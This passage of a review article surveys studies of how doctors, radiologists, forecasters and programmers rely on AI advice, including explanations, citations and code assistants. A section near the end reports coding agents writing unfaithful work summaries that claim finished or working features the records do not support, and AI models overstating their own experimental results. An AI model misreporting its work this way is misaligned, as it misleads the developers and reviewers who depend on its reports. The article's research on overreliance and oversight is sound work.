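GPT-4V's wrong explanations rarely described features that were not there. More often, they presented an ambiguous feature as a clear sign of disease. In one case the AI misclassified an unusual-looking but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation included the statement that "the shape of one half does not match the other half".

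### Doctors and students

The doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% of the time with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points, whichever version of it they used, and none of these changes was significant.

Doctors gained 25.8 points from the AI's prediction alone and 17.7 from the prediction with a written explanation. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), this difference is also not significant in the published version of the study. The results therefore don't show that explanations made the AI less useful to doctors, nor do they suggest that doctors found written explanations especially persuasive.

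The doctors and lay people did different tasks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of expertise. Comparing doctors with medical students is fairer. Xu and colleagues called people "deferential" if they gave a wrong answer in every case where the AI was wrong. After adjustment for characteristics such as age and years of experience, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students (p = .037), and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less.

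Years of practice had a less consistent effect. People with 10 to 20 years of experience deferred less often than those with one to three years, but people with 5 to 10 years or more than 20 did not differ significantly from the one-to-three-year group. This pattern does not fully match *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, which says that resilience rose directly with clinical experience.

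General reasoning ability may also have mattered. The doctors and students answered three short puzzles, one of them much like the sourdough question in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Each correct answer was associated with a 4.4-point lower chance of being deferential. This implies a gap of about 13 points between someone who solved all three and someone who solved none, which is larger than the gap between doctors and students.

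### Explanations as evidence or as a check

Xu and colleagues think doctors and lay people use AI explanations differently. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training, whereas a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an opinion. Xu told Columbia DBMI that for a less experienced user, the explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

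Suppose a doctor thinks a rash is eczema, but the AI diagnoses Lyme disease because the rash is red and roughly circular. The doctor may know that some eczema looks like that too, so those features don't rule out eczema. Someone who doesn't know this has no reason to doubt the AI's explanation.

The lay people had just learned the warning signs of melanoma. This gave them some knowledge to check the AI against, but it may have made the wrong explanations more convincing. The researchers had told GPT-4V to use the same signs, so even a wrong explanation appeared to apply them correctly. People knew that an irregular border was suspicious, but they had little experience of how irregular the borders of harmless moles can be, so they may have seen a border as irregular once GPT-4V called it that.

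The results on confidence give this account some support. When the AI was wrong, written explanations made lay people's confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy. Doctors' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy with written explanations than without AI, even when the AI was wrong. Doctors may therefore have learned something from an explanation, such as how uncertain the case was, even when it didn't improve their diagnosis.

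Explanations can also make specialists more accurate, though not always. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy when they had only the AI's prediction and 82.7% when they also had explanations. This accuracy measure gives equal weight to finding melanomas and clearing harmless moles. However, 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations.

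### How much the doctors had to lose

Wrong advice lowers accuracy only when it makes people give up right answers. Without AI, lay people would have got about 70 of 100 cases right, and doctors 11 or 12. Wrong predictions with written explanations lowered lay people's accuracy by 21 percentage points, so they lost about 30% of their right answers. If doctors had lost the same proportion, their accuracy would have fallen by about 3.5 points.

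Xu and colleagues could easily have missed a fall that small, because their comparisons between versions when the AI was wrong had margins of error of about 12 points either way. The doctors may have resisted wrong advice much better than lay people did, or they may have been misled just as easily.

The doctors were not unusually bad at diagnosis. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) gave doctors a similar task with 46 skin diseases. Primary care doctors' first diagnosis was right 14% of the time, and dermatologists' was right 27% of the time. In both experiments, doctors had to work from a photograph, without examining the patient or asking how long the rash had been there.

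Accuracy also doesn't capture a second kind of harm, which occurs when a doctor switches from one wrong diagnosis to another on the AI's advice. If a patient has lymphoma and the doctor changes the diagnosis from eczema to Lyme disease, accuracy stays the same, but the doctor has followed bad advice and the patient may get a different unsuitable treatment. To measure this, researchers would have to count how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues don't report that rate, though their supplement includes examples of photographs on which doctors followed the AI to a wrong answer. This problem doesn't arise with the lay people because they had only two options, so whenever they and the AI were both wrong, they had chosen the same answer.

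Doctors could also list the AI's suggestion below their own first choice. Many seem to have done this, since they listed the right diagnosis second or third in about 27% of cases with AI, compared with under 5% without it. They may have done the same with wrong suggestions, which would not have affected the accuracy of their first diagnosis. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain advice, since a doctor can investigate several possibilities, but doctors can do it without recognising that the advice is wrong.

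### Why the student comparison doesn't settle it

The students and doctors did the same task, so comparing them answers the first objection, that lay people and doctors did different tasks. The low baseline is still a problem. Xu and colleagues define deference by whether people were right, not by whether they gave the AI's answer, so a doctor who ignored the AI but got the same cases wrong would still count as deferential.

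This would happen often. If a doctor ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance of being right about each of two cases in which the AI was wrong, the chance of getting both wrong would be 0.885², or about 78%. For a lay person who ignored the AI and was right 69.7% of the time, it would be only about 9%.

The difference between students and doctors could arise in the same way. If, hypothetically, students had been right 8% of the time without AI, about 85% of students who ignored the AI would count as deferential, compared with 78% of doctors. This gap of about 6 points is close to the 6.7 that Xu and colleagues found, even though nobody in the example followed the AI. The students may have deferred more than the doctors, but the measure cannot distinguish deference from lower skill.

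The same problem also affects the study's finding that deferential people did worse without AI. Deferential lay people got 65.8% right on their own, compared with 72.5% for the others. It makes sense for people with less skill to rely more on advice. But less accurate people are also more likely to make their own mistakes on the cases the AI gets wrong, so part of the difference comes from the definition of deference.

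Other evidence does suggest that expertise helps people avoid some errors. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that generalists caught 92.5% of skin cancers with AI and 64.6% without it, but their specificity fell by 6.3%, meaning they raised more false alarms. Expert dermatologists caught only slightly more cancers with AI (86.3% instead of 84.2%), but their specificity stayed the same or improved. This resembles the mammography results, in which experience protected radiologists best against false alarms. The skin cancer figures combine right and wrong AI advice, so they don't show how often the experts rejected a particular mistake.

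### Dermatologists with right answers to lose

A later experiment had a higher baseline. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries multiple-choice questions about skin disease. All but three had completed their specialist training, and 20 of those had practised for at least ten years since. On their own, the 46 physicians answered 70.8% of the questions correctly, about the same as the lay people in the mole task.

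The physicians answered each question, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, which searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each citation supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose to 82.6%.

When the physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. They clearly had some ability to tell good advice from bad, more than the most experienced doctors in the Swedish ear study, but they still gave up more than a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

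What the physicians did depended heavily on the citations.

| | Adopted the AI's right answer after a wrong one of their own | Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed to support the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No citation seemed to support the AI | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

If none of the citations seemed to support the AI, the physicians almost always rejected its wrong answers. If one did, they abandoned their own right answer about two-thirds of the time. This complicates Xu and colleagues' account, because the physicians were checking the AI, as experts are supposed to, and the check sometimes misled them. Experts can treat a cited guideline as evidence, just as lay people can treat a description of a mole as evidence.

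Trusting the citations was reasonable because they were informative. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought a citation supported the AI's answer, the AI was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. Experts who rely on citations will sometimes be wrong, but they would make other mistakes if they ignored published evidence whenever it contradicted their first impression.

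The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomize which answers seemed to have support. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support in a citation, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference. The experiment also had no lay people or students, so it cannot show how much worse they would have done. When wrong predictions came with written explanations, lay people in the mole task lost a net 30% or so of their right answers, but the tasks differed too much to compare this closely with the dermatologists' 35%.

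### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In Xu and colleagues' study, the doctors who appeared resilient had made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The order may matter, because a doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis first may never form an independent view to check it against.

Among doctors who received written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's output first. Xu and colleagues treat this as an exception to the doctors' resilience. They recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and call their results "clear evidence" for doing so.

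The 19-point difference is weaker evidence than it appears. The 153 doctors were divided among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 doctors in each, so the difference amounts to fewer than four people. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, it fell to 12.1 points and was not statistically significant (p = .150). The difference also depends on the same flawed definition of deference. Lay people were also deferential more often when the AI came first, by an average of 8.4 points, but this was not significant either.

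Whether people judged first or saw the AI first made no detectable difference to their final accuracy. Doctors who judged first were about two points less accurate than those who saw the AI first (p = .57), and for lay people the difference was half a point. Order also made little difference in the mammography experiment that tested it.

It is still useful for doctors to judge first, because this records what they thought without the AI and draws attention to disagreements. Zewe describes a version in which the AI then suggests other conditions to consider instead of giving a diagnosis. But judging first is not enough to prevent overreliance. Every physician in Chanda and colleagues' experiment answered before seeing the AI's answer, yet when the AI was wrong, they abandoned more than a third of their initially correct answers.

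## Experts who reject correct advice

In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the dermatologists who gave up right answers also often kept wrong ones when the AI was right. An expert who rejects an AI's advice may have spotted an error or may just prefer their own opinion, and a single case rarely shows which. As with Person B in the example of 100 recommendations, rejecting more wrong advice counts as protection only if the expert doesn't also reject more correct advice.

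### Doctors with GPT-4

An early trial, run in late 2023, seemed to show doctors making poor use of good advice. In the trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the diagnoses the doctors considered, the evidence they gave for and against each, their final diagnosis and their proposed next steps.

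The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with only their usual resources, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. After statistical adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Fully qualified doctors gained an estimated half a point from GPT-4 and those still in training gained 3, but both figures were well within the margin of error.

Goh and colleagues did not test whether the doctors saw the right answers and dismissed them. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this explanation as a hypothesis, and *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) notes that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause. The doctors may never have seen the answers that GPT-4 gave when it worked alone. The researchers had carefully refined the instructions for that test, whereas 29 of the 50 doctors used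 chatbots less than once a month or had hardly ever tried one. The scoring also rewarded full lists of evidence, which a chatbot can write faster than a doctor with ten minutes per case.

Later trials found larger benefits, even with the same model. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors answered questions about five cases that required decisions on tests and treatment. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. The doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

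Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), reused the first trial's cases and scoring but changed how doctors used GPT-4. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, and then the AI summarised where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis. The 70 doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. Neither group that used the AI differed significantly from the AI alone, and years of experience made no significant difference.

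Everett and colleagues credit the new procedure rather than a better model. This is plausible because the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. But 39% of the doctors in their trial used generative AI every week, compared with 16% in the first, so practice may have helped too.

Neither trial reports how often doctors accepted right and wrong suggestions, so the higher scores don't prove that doctors got better at telling them apart. Among doctors who gave their own analysis first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they used the AI and fell in 8%. The AI's agreement was also less informative as a second opinion than it looked, because the AI often repeated diagnoses the doctor had already entered. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had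 entered them first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first.

The form of the advice may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, physicians with AI advice outperformed those without it overall, but neither the model's standard answers nor its lists of possible diagnoses produced a detectable improvement on their own.

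### Two opinions about one X-ray

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examined how experts weigh an AI's opinion against their own. In the study, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

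The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Few seem to have had a low opinion of the AI, since only 16% said afterwards that it was inaccurate.

Agarwal and colleagues described the radiologists' reasoning with an equation based on odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

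log(final odds) = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the evidence is also measured on a logarithmic scale. Someone who combined two independent sources perfectly would have *b* = 1 and *d* = 1. The radiologists gave much less weight to the AI's evidence (estimated *b* = 0.26) than to their own (estimated *d* = 0.88).

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI supplies independent evidence that should multiply those odds by nine. The correct estimate is then 69%, but someone who applied the radiologists' average weights would reach only 34%.

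Underweighting wastes good advice, but it can't explain why the AI sometimes made the radiologists less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that people who only give an AI too little weight still do better with it than without it, because they move in the right direction but not far enough. The AI made the radiologists more accurate when it estimated a very low probability of an abnormality, but less accurate when its estimate was in the middle of the range. It also improved the accuracy of radiologists who were unsure and reduced it for those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

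The researchers attribute this to radiologists treating the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same image. For example, a radiologist may notice a faint shadow and raise their estimate slightly. If the AI then gives a moderately high probability because of the same shadow, the radiologist may raise the estimate again, counting one piece of evidence twice. When the AI's estimates were between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised theirs on average, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them.

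These radiologists were therefore too reluctant to use the AI's advice and poor at judging when it contained new information. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases are best left to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone. However, radiologists do not always underweight AI advice, since wrong suggestions easily swayed many of those who read mammograms.

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite research showing that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more, which suggests that calibration helps where skill alone does not.

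### Forecasters who discounted everyone

Experts who reject an algorithm's advice may not be objecting to algorithms in particular. Logg and colleagues (2019) tested this with 70 American national security professionals and 301 online workers. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and made forecasts about Tesla's sales, sanctions over a cyber attack, and the start of Britain's formal departure from the European Union. They all then received the same advice and could change their answers. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from people.

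Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice. Someone who starts at 40%, hears 20% and settles on 34% has moved 30% of the way, which is typical in research on advice. Lay people moved further when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. The professionals moved less than 30% of the way and heavily discounted advice from either source, so they were resisting because they preferred their own judgement, not because they distrusted machines. People who said they were more familiar with algorithms also took less advice from either source.

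The professionals' forecasts were less accurate than lay people's when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm, and about as accurate when it supposedly came from people. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals were less accurate because they discounted the algorithm's advice.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it depends on how three events turned out. The researchers scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong). The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Britain, but 1.55 on cyber sanctions, because it gave a 12% chance to something that happened two days before the deadline. Its average of 0.68 was worse than the 0.50 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. An expert who ignored the cyber advice was right to do so, but the analysis doesn't show whether the professionals ignored bad advice more than good.

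### People who overrate their own skill

If experts reject advice because they trust themselves, it matters whether that trust is justified. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 online participants four-option logic questions. After answering each question, participants saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on four of the first six questions. Participants then estimated how many of their six final answers were correct, and the researchers compared this estimate with their real score.

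| How people estimated their score | Took right advice after a wrong answer | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 27% | 27% | 45% |
| Accurately | 58% | 41% | 61% |
| Too low | 65% | 67% | 72% |

People who overestimated their scores rejected far more correct advice than the others but were no better at resisting wrong advice. They switched to the AI's answer less often overall. If the researchers had counted only how often people followed the AI, they could have mistaken this for healthy scepticism.

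However, this result comes partly from He and colleagues' method. They classified people by comparing their estimates with their scores after the AI's advice. Suppose two people both think they got four questions right. One took the AI's good advice and did get four, while the other rejected it and got two. The second person counts as overconfident because they rejected the advice, even if both began with the same opinion of their ability.

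Some participants then received a four-question tutorial that gave the right answers and explained their mistakes. The average error in people's estimates of their own scores fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overestimated themselves accepted right advice 36% of the time, up from 24%, and kept 52% of their right answers when given wrong advice, up from 29%. These gains were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses.

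The tutorial appeared to harm people who had underestimated themselves. Their acceptance of correct advice fell from 68% to 45%, the share of correct answers they kept when given wrong advice fell from 72% to 30%, and their accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. He et al. suggest that learning how well they had done may have made these people feel superior to the AI. That would explain why they rejected correct advice, but it doesn't explain why they also became more likely to abandon correct answers when the advice was wrong.

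Chance may explain much of both changes. People who underestimated their scores had often done unusually well on the first six questions, and people who overestimated them had often done unusually badly. Both groups would probably have moved towards the average on the next six without any tutorial, and they finished close together, at 55% and 51% accuracy. Across all participants, the tutorial did not significantly change performance on the second set. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that correcting people's opinions of themselves will help them judge advice better.

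### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

Experts may also reject advice because evaluating it takes effort. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using an AI's output because considering it was so demanding. The paper's own experiment, published in October 2026, tested whether people accept more advice from an AI that offers less of it.

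The 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. The AI always gave one group advice. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two decisions it displayed "No advice available". The researchers chose those two decisions at random, and the advice was always sound. They measured how often people accepted advice on the last two decisions.

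| | AI always advised | AI sometimes gave no advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their expertise highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect differed significantly between the two groups, though the fall among people with lower self-ratings could have been due to chance. The top group was the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skill highest, and they may not have been experts. Self-ratings predicted how participants responded to the missing advice, but their accuracy before advice did not.

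Among self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 57% early in the experiment to 41% later when the AI always advised. When there were occasional gaps in the advice, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. The gaps therefore seem mainly to have kept people from losing patience with the AI. Self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding with gaps, but the reduced effort accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance, leaving most of the effect unexplained.

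Some of the rejected advice would not have helped. Each question had two equally good answers, and on the last two decisions, if a participant had already chosen one, the AI recommended the other, so keeping the original answer was just as good. But an exploratory analysis found that occasional gaps improved self-rated experts' final accuracy relative to everyone else's, so at least some of the extra acceptance was useful.

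The study cannot show whether self-rated experts would also have accepted more wrong advice, because it included no wrong advice. Another experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, shows why it matters to test both. Breaking the AI's advice into parts and adding explanations made people follow right advice more often, but had no detectable effect on how often they corrected wrong advice. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people who overruled it introduced more than twice as many errors as they fixed. Overruling it at random would have introduced at least three times as many errors as it fixed, so people's objections were only slightly better than chance.

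## Programmers using code assistants

If technical expertise protects anyone from overrelying on AI, it should protect programmers. They can check AI output more easily than radiologists can, because they can run the code. Many of them also know something about how AI systems work and use one every day.

But code can run and still be wrong. Even programmers who catch the errors may not know whether an assistant saves them time, since they rarely do the same job both with and without it. Researchers have studied both problems.

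### Two early experiments on security

Security flaws are easy to miss because code that lets attackers in usually still works for ordinary users. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people five short programming tasks, each with a type of security risk that introductory courses cover. About two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates, and 15% wrote code professionally. All could search the internet, and 33 could also use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The table shows how many answers were fully secure.

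| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Restricting access to files (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Formatting a number (C) | 21% | 14% |

The assistant often produced code that worked but was insecure. In the database task, 36% of people with the assistant left their code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of people without it. In this attack, someone types a database command where a name, for example, should go. Yet in every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs.

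The comparison group had only 14 members. When Perry and colleagues adjusted for programming experience and security training, the overall difference in security narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .056).

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found much less harm. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, some with a Codex-based assistant and some without. Students with the assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. In the assisted students' programs, 63% of the bugs were in code the students had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted.

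The choice of task explains much of the disagreement. Perry's tasks often depended on one decision, such as which encryption library to use, and the assistant tended to get such decisions wrong. Serious bugs in a C program like the shopping list are mostly memory-handling mistakes, which students also make without an assistant. Perry's own C task showed no clear harm either, perhaps because the assistant often answered in JavaScript or Go and nobody copied its output directly, so it had little chance to mislead participants.

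The two studies also measured security differently. Perry and colleagues graded each answer as a whole, so one bad choice could make it insecure, whereas Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs across a longer program. Sandoval's students also had more time and a set of ready-made tests, which gave them more chances to find mistakes.

Perry and colleagues found some signs that expertise helped. Across the five tasks, people who had taken a security class had about 1.9 times the odds of writing a secure answer (p = .049). More years of programming were also associated with secure answers, but this result narrowly missed significance (p = .059). These results suggest that trained people wrote safer code in general, but they don't show that the assistant misled them less.

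Copying rates are more direct evidence. In the encryption task, participants without security experience copied 22.4% of the assistant's outputs, and those with experience copied 9.2%. In the database task, the figures were 25.3% and 6.7%. In the other three tasks, experience made almost no difference.

People who wrote secure answers also trusted the assistant less. In the file task, their average trust rating was 1.5, compared with 4.0 among people whose answers were insecure. But only about four people using the assistant solved that task securely. They also gave their ratings afterwards, so finding a flaw may have caused their distrust rather than resulted from it. Distrust alone would not have made the code secure. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from the assistant's output, so most of these people had done much of the work themselves.

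### Defects that pass the tests

Codex only suggested code, and the programmer had to run it. Current coding agents can edit files, run tests and fix what fails, so the errors that remain are more likely to be ones the tests don't reveal. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a defect. For example, a program for totalling a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

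| Self-rated skill in Python | Participants | Hidden defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

General distrust can't easily explain why skilled programmers did better, because people have to find a defect before they can fix it. But the advanced group still left about six of the 14 defects unfixed. People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents did not fix detectably more defects than people who seldom did.

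The participants were aged 19 to 35 and rated their own skill, and only seven called themselves advanced. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how senior and junior professionals would compare.

In 65 of the 71 attempts the researchers analysed, participants did more to check the code than run the required checks. But in 23 attempts they did only something generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to review its own work. To expose the refund error by testing, someone had to enter a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance wasn't zero. Thinking of that test takes some knowledge of how such programs go wrong, which may be why skill helped. In five attempts, people produced evidence of the defect but failed to recognise it.

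Participants were usually confident in their finished code even when the defect remained, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of 43 such attempts.

Feedback may have helped, as it did in the conversations about physics and logic puzzles. After participants saw their results on the first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three, but their confidence hardly changed. A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is only weak evidence that one success is enough to make people relax.

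Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured more directly how well programmers tell right code from wrong. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result. Half of the assertions were wrong. One function returned the items that two lists had in common. Its wrong assertion looked plausible but would have rejected a correct result if a shared item appeared twice in the first list.

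The programmers accepted 74% of the right assertions and 51% of the wrong ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.62, between Person A's and Person B's in the example of 100 recommendations. Like both of them, the programmers leaned towards accepting. Their confidence was roughly 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong.

Comments explaining the assertions did not improve the programmers' judgement overall. Programmers were more confident when a comment described the assertion inaccurately or incompletely than when there was no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99), and less accurate than when the comment was good. Unlike lay people judging a mole, programmers can check an explanation against the code beside it, but bad explanations still reassured them.

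### How experienced programmers check

Experienced programmers report checking AI code more carefully. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, about half of those with eight or more years' experience said they thoroughly read every line of AI code before running it, compared with about one in ten of those with up to seven years. But 99.1% of all respondents, including nearly all the careful readers, had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

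Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe's *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 54 professional developers, 54 novices and 54 people with no programming background. All practised "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI and judging the result mainly by running it. The groups had similar views of the strengths and weaknesses of AI code, but about 45% of the professionals said they always checked it, and the only people who said they never did were non-programmers. The professionals therefore differed from the others less in knowing that AI code can be faulty than in checking it, which depends partly on being able to read the code.

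Both surveys rely on people's descriptions of their own diligence, which an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives reason to doubt. Participants who rated themselves as more thorough than others did not spend significantly more time on the tasks or run the code significantly more often. Their ratings did track changes in their own behaviour from one task to the next. A senior developer may therefore know when she has been careless without knowing whether she is more careful than a junior colleague.

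The way code is presented also influences expert programmers. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, compared the JavaScript code that 173 programmers submitted with solutions an AI had offered them. The presence of comments in the AI's code affected how much of it people adopted, regardless of their expertise. Comments don't change what code does, but they can make it easier to check, so people who adopt commented code are not necessarily being fooled.

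Some programmers are wary of AI code in general, which is different from spotting its errors. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four real security flaws. After each choice, the researchers said that a person had written one fix and an AI the other, although AI models had written both. Most participants ignored this information, but some switched to the fix labeled as human-written, and a few admitted that they were biased against AI. Following the false label could not help anyone choose the better fix.

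Reviewers may also be less critical when the author seems experienced. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), reviewers judged identical code more favourably when its listed author had a senior title, while disclosing AI use made no detectable difference. A senior developer who submits an agent's code under their own name may therefore get an easier review than a junior developer would for the same code.

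### When an agent hands over a whole change

A programmer who accepts one suggested line at a time sees each line in context, but an agent may change a dozen files while the programmer does something else, then present the work with a summary. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), developers use such summaries to decide what to review, accept or investigate. A wrong summary can therefore draw their attention away from an error, much as a missing mark on a mammogram seems to have done for the NHS readers.

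The same study examined real conversations between developers and agents. It found that agents had reported completed work or correct behaviour that the records did not support, sometimes alongside genuine edits and passing tests. A partly true report is harder to dismiss than a wholly false one because the parts a developer checks may all be right.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to verify, item by item, that a feature was complete and working. The agent reported that all 10 tasks were in place, but when the developer tried to use the feature, it failed because a column was missing from the database.

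Errors of this kind also occur in AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that AI models overstated the results when they wrote up their own experiments.

Summaries also reach people who had no part in the work. On shared software projects, a developer or agent usually proposes a change through a pull request, which others can review before merging it. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) points out that reviewers learn a change's purpose and scope from its description, which may not match the code.

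Many of these changes seem to get little human scrutiny. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests by agents, or 22%. Someone may have read some of the others and found nothing to criticise. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. When there was a review, other automated agents often did much of it, and people tended to steer the agent that wrote the code rather than examine the code independently.

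Delegating a whole change also leaves programmers with less understanding of their own code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code. Others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about what their code contained and how it worked.

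Students who scored higher on an initial test of web programming understood their code better, with or without the agent. But among those using the agent, this knowledge did not predict how well the finished game met the requirements, so the games did not reveal differences in skill that would matter when someone had to find an error. This fits an industry survey cited in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains and the most difficulty reviewing agents' output.

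Usage data in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, more often let it act without asking for approval, but also interrupted it more often. They may have learned when to step in. They may also have become complacent about whatever didn't catch their eye. Researchers would need a record of the errors these users missed to distinguish between the two explanations.

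A second AI system can catch some of the bugs that people miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real bugs from past pull requests. The best one, based on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards, which had presumably got past any human review. Since it missed a fifth of the bugs that people had caught before merging, replacing human reviewers with it would let through some bugs that they now catch.

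### Slower with AI, but convinced they were faster

Programmers can be careful about an assistant's code and still misjudge how much the assistant helps. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

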